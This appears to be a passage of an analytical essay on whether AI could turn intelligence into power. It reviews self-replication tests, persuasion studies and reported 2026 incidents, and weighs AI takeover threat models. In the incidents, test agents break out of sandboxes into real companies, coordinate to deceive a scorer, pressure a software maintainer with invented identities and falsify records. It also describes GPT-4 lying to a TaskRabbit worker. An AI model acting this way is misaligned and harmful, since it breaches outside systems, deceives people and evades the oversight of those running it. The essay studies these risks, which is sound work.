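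Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. They had fire and spears, and they reached Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But he is right that humans had roughly modern brains for a very long time before they had anything like modern power. The chimpanzee argument therefore can't show that greater intelligence brings power quickly.

It can still show that some mental difference was necessary, because chimpanzees have had just as long and have built up very little. The difference may lie mainly in learning from others. Henrich describes a 2007 experiment in which chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children took the same tests. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Barak and Edelman likewise think the human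 ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the gap in individual intelligence. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more previous work to build on.

In other pairs of species, greater intelligence brings less control. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats. Elephants have no apparent wish to, but humans have long wanted to get rid of malarial mosquitoes, and malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Barak and Edelman, who doubt that an AI's intelligence would make it hugely persuasive, note that it is hard to talk a dog out of a bone. People do get the bone eventually, but usually by offering the dog meat, which is a physical resource they must have first.

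### One mind or many

The evidence about people, societies and species conflicts if intelligence means the ability of a single mind. Clever individuals do moderately well, while clever species and perhaps clever countries do extremely well. The conflict mostly disappears if power comes from large populations whose members share what they learn. Alice had a clever mind but no such population around her, and although Trevithick had both, other people kept most of the gains.

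An AI system that people can copy may have more in common with such a population than with a lone genius. A human society takes about twenty years to educate each new member, whereas a new copy starts with everything its original knew. If one copy finds a better way to do something, the others can use it as soon as they have a way to share it, such as common notes or further training. If the copies all have the same goal, spillovers are no longer a loss, because it doesn't matter to the group which copy has an idea and which one profits from it.

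The comparison has limits, since cumulative culture improves partly because people try different things, while identical copies may all try the same thing and make the same mistake. A thousand copies of one adviser might offer only one opinion. Giving them different tasks and experiences would help, but it might weaken the unity that made them effective.

Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary commercial competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between a firm run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They doubt the all-AI firm would have an overwhelming advantage, because its rival would have most of the same abilities.

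A population of copies would also need a place in the wider economy. Grace notes that people's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or let them vote, and that humans may choose to give AI systems few of these opportunities. A million brilliant copies with no right to own anything would have to work through people or take what they needed. The size of the population would also depend on a physical resource, since running twice as many copies at the same speed takes about twice as much compute.

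## What AI agents have obtained over networks in tests and incidents

AI copies that owned nothing would have to get compute, money and human help from others. MIRI's FAQ treats an Internet connection as enough to start. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of that claim in controlled conditions. Between April and July 2026, agents running on models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real organisations' computers, though nobody had planned for them to do so.

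An agent can read a company's files and run programs on its machines without having a secure hold on them. To hold a resource as firmly as an owner does, an agent must still be able to use it after other people have noticed and objected. Information is a partial exception, because an agent may keep copies of files after it loses access to the originals.

### Compute

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published RepliBench. Its 86 tasks measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself onto new computers. The agent would need to obtain money and compute, copy its own weights (the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model), install them on another machine and keep the copy running for a long time.

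The five models in the first trial could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks for new customers and to set up copies that would keep working. None of them posed a credible threat of replicating by itself at that stage.

Where possible, the testers replaced cloud providers and payment companies with simulations. They also tested the skills separately, so AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can. For example, a model with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent stages would have only a 13 percent chance of completing all four. It could try again after a failure if nobody had noticed the first attempt.

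Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI labels these tasks "simplified self-replication" in its charts. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers, and it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

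So the models did worst at the steps that depend most on other people's property and consent. But AISI's published RepliBench results stop in the third quarter of 2025, before the models involved in the 2026 incidents were released, and those models may do better.

AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took over a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 attempts in May 2026, compared with 3 out of 10 in April. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in about 3 out of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions couldn't check these figures against AISI's own page, and with so few attempts the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The scores also measure only how often an agent gets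 in, not how long it could stay in a real company's network, which would depend on how quickly the staff noticed and what they did next.

### Money

The best-known tests of whether agents can make money involve vending machines. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs gave each model $500 and a simulated machine. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried the task once finished with about $840. But Sonnet lost money in its worst run, and in another run it treated the daily fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

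In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took a later version of the test, which covers a simulated year, and turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average. That is four doublings in a year. A business growing at that rate would double twenty times in five years, but a vending machine's sales are too limited to sustain such growth.

Real shops have been harder to run. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let employees talk it into discounts and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. The shop lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. The Wall Street Journal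 tried a version in its newsroom around the same time, and reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, leaving it more than $1,000 in the red.

These trials test business sense more than the ability to acquire resources. People gave the agents starting money, bank accounts and the legal right to trade, and moved the goods for them. The profits belonged to the companies running the trials. An agent that had escaped human control would first have to find an account that nobody would freeze. The newsroom trial also shows that an agent that deals with the public can be talked out of its money.

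### The help of people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations, that compared AI models with very good human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

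Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Most of that advantage seems to have come from speed. The models wrote replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A model made to write at human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This fits what Grace expected about brief, fast exchanges.

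Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether a conversation could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Over 1,528 conversations, the AI's effect comes to about £325 in additional donations.

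Raising three times as much as professionals do is impressive, and it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion. But this test has the weakness they found in earlier ones, since people could lose only a small bonus. The researchers had also paid the participants to take part, and the donations went to a well-known charity, so a stranger asking for a server password would have a harder time.

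The effects faded too. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Ten minutes of conversation may be enough to obtain a single favour, such as a payment, but a person would presumably need more conversations to keep helping for months, or their own reason to help, as Cortés's allies had.

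### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that would normally stop them from attacking computers. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents reached the Internet and looked for anything that might help them pass, which led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

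In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. This happened between 11 and 13 July, and the agents took less than 13 hours to go from a single server unit to administrator-level access across several clusters.

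Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools first detected the intrusion. The company also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Both uses illustrate Grace's point that people would have better tools by then too. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and published its account on 16 July, still without knowing whose agents were responsible.

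When Hugging Face staff gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can run on their own machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that nobody had connected the separate alerts during the attack.

It therefore isn't clear that Hugging Face drove the agents out, and they may have left because their test runs ended. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

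Agents controlled a server inside OpenAI for nine days. They gained administrator access on 26 June to the server, which supplied test environments with software. An alert went off the next day, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The agents kept control until 5 July, when staff took the server offline after heavy traffic from the agents crashed it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

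That last episode prompted the investigation in which OpenAI, on 20 July, linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped running the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

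### Seven hundred recruits

The agents in the Hugging Face incident did obtain one resource in large amounts: each other's work. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Others passed work on to agents below them. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. The group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone. This cooperation developed in only a few days.

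It also had plenty of what Elkus calls friction. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents had quickly found a way to produce answers that would pass the test, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Much of the later work, including the attack in which several hundred agents broke into Hugging Face, was an attempt to understand and deceive that scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check.

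OpenAI supplied the hardware and electricity, so the agents didn't have to pay for them. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, mostly because there was too much material for people to read. An agent without such support would have to obtain enough compute for a thousand other agents before it could run them.

### Anthropic's three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no Internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environments.

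In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

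In the remaining case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's systems.

To publish the package, the agent had needed an account, which required an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't ask for a number, so it didn't need the money. The agent could get its code onto 15 strangers' machines but couldn't get enough money for a phone number, so access to computers evidently doesn't turn into money automatically.

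Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Most agents presumably had no reason to look for targets outside the exercise, so this figure doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. By 30 July, Anthropic had got in touch with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### The maintainer who said no

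AISI's own agents gained less access, although AISI had deliberately connected them to the Internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 attempts were by Mythos 5, which went outside the test in about one in five of its 43 attempts.

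In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer, who refused to approve the code. The agent also tried to get strangers to run files it sent them. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for opening such code.

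The people in Hackenburg's experiments had agreed to a conversation and had little to lose, whereas the maintainer was looking for problems and could read the code instead of relying on its supporters' claims. Even so, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

The agents obtained some online accounts. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. On 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, and AISI and the code-hosting site GitHub removed what the agents had left on the site.

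Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing organisation had found further attempts by agents under test to compromise outside systems in July, and that some had succeeded.

AndreyEx's Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the real mathematics test, for administrators' credentials and private records.

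Epoch noticed and set up a decoy for the agents to attack, along with a hotline for messaging its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the hotline 487 messages. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some of the agents recognised the switch and got back to the real one.

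### How long the agents kept what they had

| What agents reached | How long | Who noticed first | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal software server | Nine days | OpenAI's monitoring | A crash, after which staff took it offline |
| Hugging Face's servers | About two days | Hugging Face | The runs ended, and Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
| Systems that ran the PyPI package | Package online for about an hour | PyPI's automatic checks | PyPI removed the package |
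| Two other organisations in Anthropic's tests | Within individual test runs | Anthropic, in its July review | Opus 4.7's runs ended; the research model stopped by itself |
| GitHub accounts in AISI's test | Up to three days | AISI's monitoring | AISI stopped the runs, and GitHub helped remove what was left |

No agent in these cases is known to have kept control of a computer, an account or any money after its owner found out. The closest they came to lasting control was passing access on to each other. At OpenAI, one group of agents left keys that let another group back in after the first had gone, and AISI's agents did much the same with accounts. Because shutting down an agent doesn't remove this access, someone also has to find any keys or accounts it left behind.

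The stolen information is harder to recover. Hugging Face could make a stolen password useless by changing it, but no change to its own machines could erase a stolen copy of its source code. However, the agents that took the code ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them from using it by shutting them down.

The absence of a known case also doesn't show that none has occurred. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its records, and two of the victims had noticed nothing before then. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7 percent of the runs it checked. If an agent had kept a rented server without being detected, the table would not include it.

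### Easy access, or missing safeguards?

Sceptics can fairly object that the testers made things easy. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all removed filters that normally stop models from carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic had left Internet access on by mistake, and AISI had provided it deliberately. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on released products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked it. The companies are judging their own products, but the safeguards would probably have made some difference.

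However, those safeguards restrain the attacker. Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's tests had their ordinary defences in place, and the agents still got in. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would attack someone, but good evidence of how well ordinary organisations resist an agent that does. Restraints can also be unreliable. Within about ten days, three organisations with a professional interest in AI security discovered that their agents had been attacking outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give each system only the access its task requires looks sensible after this, but OpenAI had tried to do roughly that, and its agents found further access.

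The events of 2026 favour Yudkowsky's side on whether AI agents can reach computers. That year, agents broke into real companies in under a day, without a person directing them, while trying to pass a test. In 2025 it was still reasonable to wonder whether they could do this.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics on whether AI agents can acquire resources of their own. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator access to other people's machines but ended with no compute of their own, and the one agent that needed money failed to get any. The business trials produced profits only when people provided the starting capital and the shop. Human criminals do turn stolen access into money, so it is possible to get from access to ownership.

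In the incidents, the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and had no further use for the servers when a run ended. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and says that none copied itself out of its test environment. The incidents therefore don't show how long an agent would keep a server if that were its aim. The replication tests are more relevant to that question, and in those tests the models' weaknesses included obtaining a new computer and keeping it.

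## From network access to factories, weapons and human help

North Korea regularly steals money by hacking and spends it on weapons. As far as anyone knows, no AI agent has done this. North Korea's hackers are people, and a government shelters them. But they carry out the thefts by computer, so their record is the best available measure of how much physical force an attacker can gain through a network connection.

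### Six billion dollars in twenty minutes

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in 20 minutes. They seem to have got in through an engineer's laptop, and the North Korean unit that the FBI blames may have only a dozen or so members, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. North Korea denies involvement. The previous record was the $1.46 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) also traces that theft to one developer's laptop.

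Keeping the money was harder. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that currency issuers and other firms helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day, and that the FBI listed 628 addresses and urged crypto businesses to block them. Coins that aren't frozen still won't buy missile parts directly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year* (2026) describes a report by 11 governments, which found that North Korea relies on its citizens abroad, and on helpers in China, Russia, Cambodia and Vietnam, to turn stolen crypto into ordinary money. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) reports that some of it also passes through organised crime networks and cash. An AI would need such people too, and would have no country for them to deliver the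 goods to.

Military budgets are far larger than any of these thefts. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending, puts world military expenditure in 2025 at $2,887 billion. The table's total for all crypto theft comes from the analysis firm Chainalysis, as reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025).

| | Amount | Compared with world military spending in 2025 |
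|---|---|---|
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.46 billion | 0.05% |
| All North Korean crypto theft, 2025 | $2.02 billion | 0.07% |
| All crypto theft, 2025 | $3.4 billion | 0.12% |
| Binance theft, 2026, before the freeze | $6.3 billion | 0.22% |
| Russian military spending, 2025 | $190 billion | 6.6% |
| Chinese military spending, 2025 | $336 billion | 12% |
| US military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | 33% |

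The proceeds of the Binance theft would fund the American armed forces for less than two and a half days. Matching world military spending would take about 458 thefts of that size every year, and people would stop accepting the coins long before there were that many.

But the sums are enormous for a poor country. In CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea*, the defence analyst Lee Ho-ryung estimates that the Binance theft equals about a sixth of North Korea's annual national income, and it is roughly 15 times what the country earned from exports last year. UN experts said in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40 percent of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programmes.

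So theft can contribute a lot to arming a state. But North Korea already had territory, soldiers, engineers and decades of weapons research, and Lee points out that it still has to buy parts, build factories and make the weapons. An AI with the same money but none of these advantages would have to find someone willing to sell it an army.

### What rogue copies might earn

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered AI agents that copy themselves and run without human control. METR calculated that the agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market in business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. It saw no decisive barrier to their population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. The agents could buy chips through shell companies, or buy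 gaming chips in shops. METR thought gaming chips made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

Suppose the agents made $300 million. A leading AI chip cost roughly $30,000 at the time, so they could buy 10,000 chips if they spent nothing on electricity, buildings or staff. Meta used 16,384 such chips in 2024 to train a single model. The agents could therefore afford a serious computing operation, but hardly one that would rival a large AI company's.

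The 5 percent is an assumption that METR made before agents had broken into real companies on their own. Today's agents are probably better at fraud than METR had in mind, but banks would also have better tools for spotting it. As the Binance theft shows, a thief can lose nearly half the money on the first day.

### Centrifuges, circuit breakers and a steam turbine

Hacking can also affect machines directly. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers generally attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, while operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the software on real centrifuges of the same type, so preparing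 the attack took a good deal of hardware.

In December 2015, attackers took over the operators' controls at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at substations. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Engineers drove out and closed the breakers by hand. A year later, a more automated attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

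The most recent large case was in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national computer emergency team CERT Polska, describes attacks in December 2025 on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that heats almost half a million homes and other customers. The attackers had been inside the heating plant's network for months, but security software blocked the program they had written to wipe its data (Help Net Security, *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access*, 2026). They also damaged control equipment at the farms, which kept generating electricity. Some of that equipment was beyond repair, according to the security company Dragos (The Hacker News, *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid*, 2026).

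The attackers did disrupt a second heating plant, which CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed only in August, after an investigation of more than three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* describes how they moved from a wind farm's firewall to a mobile router, then through a private mobile network to a controller in the plant that still had its factory password. From there they stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set a password to keep staff from restarting them.

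| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, around 2009–2010 | Years | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours |
| Poland, 2025, first heating plant and farms | Months at the heating plant | Broken control equipment | Generation never stopped |
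| Poland, 2025, second heating plant | Not published | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short outage, with no customers losing power |
| Britain, 2026 | Not published | One small generator offline | Four days |

Help Net Security reported the British case in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) and said the attack had no noticeable effect on the national supply.

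In all of these cases the attackers broke or stopped something without gaining lasting use of it. Cutting power in western Ukraine, for example, didn't give anyone else electricity. In the contest formula, such attacks reduce the rival's resources without adding to the attacker's. An AI that attacked the power grid might reduce its own resources too, because it runs on the same grid.

Past attacks may understate what is possible. Most of the attackers were states with reasons to hold back, and an AI might prepare much faster, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. Recovery has been quick partly because engineers had only a few sites to visit. An attack on hundreds of sites at once could keep them busy for weeks, especially if it destroyed large transformers, which take years to replace.

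### Weapons without a network connection

A network attack can't fire a rifle, load a howitzer or move a crate of shells. It also can't reach most old tanks, which have no data connection. Launching an American land-based nuclear missile requires officers underground to turn keys, and until 2019 the system that carried their orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Old plant machinery is also difficult to hack. The Ukrainian engineers could restore power by hand because their substations still had manual controls.

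Isolating a system from the Internet does not fully protect it. Natanz had no Internet connection, but Stuxnet probably got in on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. Newer weapons also contain far more software, which makes them easier to reach. But someone who hijacks a drone controls it only until the battery runs out. A person then has to collect it, charge it and fit another warhead, so hijacking alone would not provide a lasting air force.

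### Robots and the parts inside them

Robots could do the charging and fitting if there were enough capable ones. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement and would be of little use for changing a truck's tyre.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots, 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoids, about one for every 200,000 workers in the world, and buyers mostly wanted them for research or marketing.

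Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust a trend that starts from almost nothing, so they looked for the parts that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gear sets that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, are scarce. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Even if humanoid makers bought the world's entire current output of the scarcest kinds, they would have enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

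Factories also take time to build, six to nine months for the quickest Chinese projects and usually two years or more for Western ones. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million.

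These forecasts assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so a very capable AI might exceed the forecasts. Even so, an AI that wanted a robot workforce this decade would depend for years on tens of thousands of people, any of whom could stop working.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reasonable answer in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that software holds robots back more than hardware does, and that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be by then. They also think companies might put AI systems in charge of whole fleets of robots, in which case the AI wouldn't need to build or steal any.

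### Chips, power and upkeep

Chips are harder to make than robots. Even with government subsidies and decades of experience, the Taiwanese company TSMC took from 2021 to late 2024 to build its first factory in Arizona and reach volume production. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Power equipment is slow to obtain too. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a buyer of a large transformer would wait about two and a half years on average.

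An AI could run for some time on the chips that already exist, if someone maintained them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on those 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faults in the processors and their memory caused roughly 220 of them. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required major human effort.

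A data centre can therefore run for weeks with little help, but not for years. If each of those 220 faults had required a new chip, Meta would have had to replace about 9 percent of the chips a year. Electricity is a more urgent problem, because backup generators typically carry fuel for a day or two, and power stations need operators, repairs and deliveries. An AI that got rid of its human suppliers too early could lose power within a week.

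Those who expect a fast takeover reply with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving behind one AI as able as von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last for decades, and houses all over the world contain usable chips. Each chip and panel that the robots scavenged would run another copy of the AI, and the copies could build more robots from spare parts. Because they would be in no hurry, the copies could eventually make crude chips by slow methods that no company would pay for.

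This may well be right, and it weakens the claim that an AI can't survive without modern supply chains. But the scenario assumes that everyone who might interfere is already gone. If people were still around, the two robots would have to scavenge solar panels for years without anyone noticing.

### How fast could industry grow?

Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who wrote the Persuasion essay on the limits of superintelligence, thinks recent history has misled people about how fast companies can grow. Google and Meta grew quickly because software needs few new physical devices. Companies that make physical products have to test designs and revise the ones that fail, and he doubts that any amount of intelligence could simulate materials well enough to avoid this.

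The Modern War Institute gives a wartime example of the same process. The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter, became a great success only after pilots complained about its range and high-altitude performance and engineers fitted a different engine. A better designer might have chosen that engine at the start. Fukuyama is too confident in ruling this out, because better simulation already spares engineers from building many prototypes. But someone would still have had to fly the aircraft to be sure it worked.

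The opposite case begins with robots that can do any physical job. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades, because machines could make more machines without running short of workers. To take invented figures, if every $100 of factories and equipment produced $70 of new factories and equipment each year, after accounting for repairs, and the owners reinvested all of it as it was produced, the total would double in about a year.

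In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought discuss even faster growth. They divide such an industrial explosion into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then autonomous factories and robots reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The first phase needs no new robots. For example, an untrained person with an earpiece could repair a pump by following instructions. Davidson and MacAskill also consider a case for output doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

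There is some precedent for doubling in a year. Among the cases that Denain and Rivière collected, American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every five or six months. But much of that growth came from converting car factories to war work, and an economy that is trying to double everything has no spare industry to convert. The United States took four years to build up its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Input-output tables also omit delays such as the wait for transformers, because they record only what industries buy.

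A yearly doubling would transform the world economy, but by the catch-up formula, a newcomer with a millionth of its rival's resources would still need about 20 years to catch up. A weekly doubling would cut that to about 20 weeks, but it seems to depend on the later phases, for which there is no working example outside biology.

The fast estimates also describe an economy whose owners want to automate it, and who pay for the factories, grant the permits and connect the power. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin considers an AI that lacks their consent. He argues that to rule a world without humans, it would need its own industry to make robots and chips. An industry built from conventional robots would be visible, and other countries could attack it before it was finished. Secret data centres would help the AI survive,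 but its industry would be hard to hide because it would have to grow to about the size of the world economy.

Turchin guesses that an AI in control of a country might take around a year to build this infrastructure, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. TSMC took more than three times as long to build one factory. His guess looks too short unless the country already had chip factories or the AI was extraordinarily good at building them, but his point about visibility holds however fast the work goes. Even with a doubling time of a year, satellites would have many chances to photograph the site.

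### Other people's hands

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could avoid most of these delays by getting people to help. It could pay, trick or blackmail them, or just ask, and they mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. If Anyone Builds It also suggests that a superintelligence might need no more than a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

Crime bosses who built their power inside prison are a better comparison for an AI that starts with nothing than bosses who were already feared when they were jailed. Eight prisoners founded the Brazilian gang Primeiro Comando da Capital inside a prison in 1993. In 2006 its leaders used smuggled mobile phones to direct a wave of attacks that brought much of São Paulo to a standstill, and by most estimates it now has tens of thousands of members. The founders had a recruiting advantage that an AI lacks, because their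 first followers lived in the same cells and couldn't leave. The attacks also came 13 years after the gang was founded, and it still doesn't govern São Paulo.

Cases of AI systems directing people are much smaller in scale. In 2023, while testing GPT-4 before its release, the group that became METR had it persuade a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. The model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the lie worked. A researcher carried out the model's steps on the website, so the test doesn't show that the model could have done the whole task by itself.

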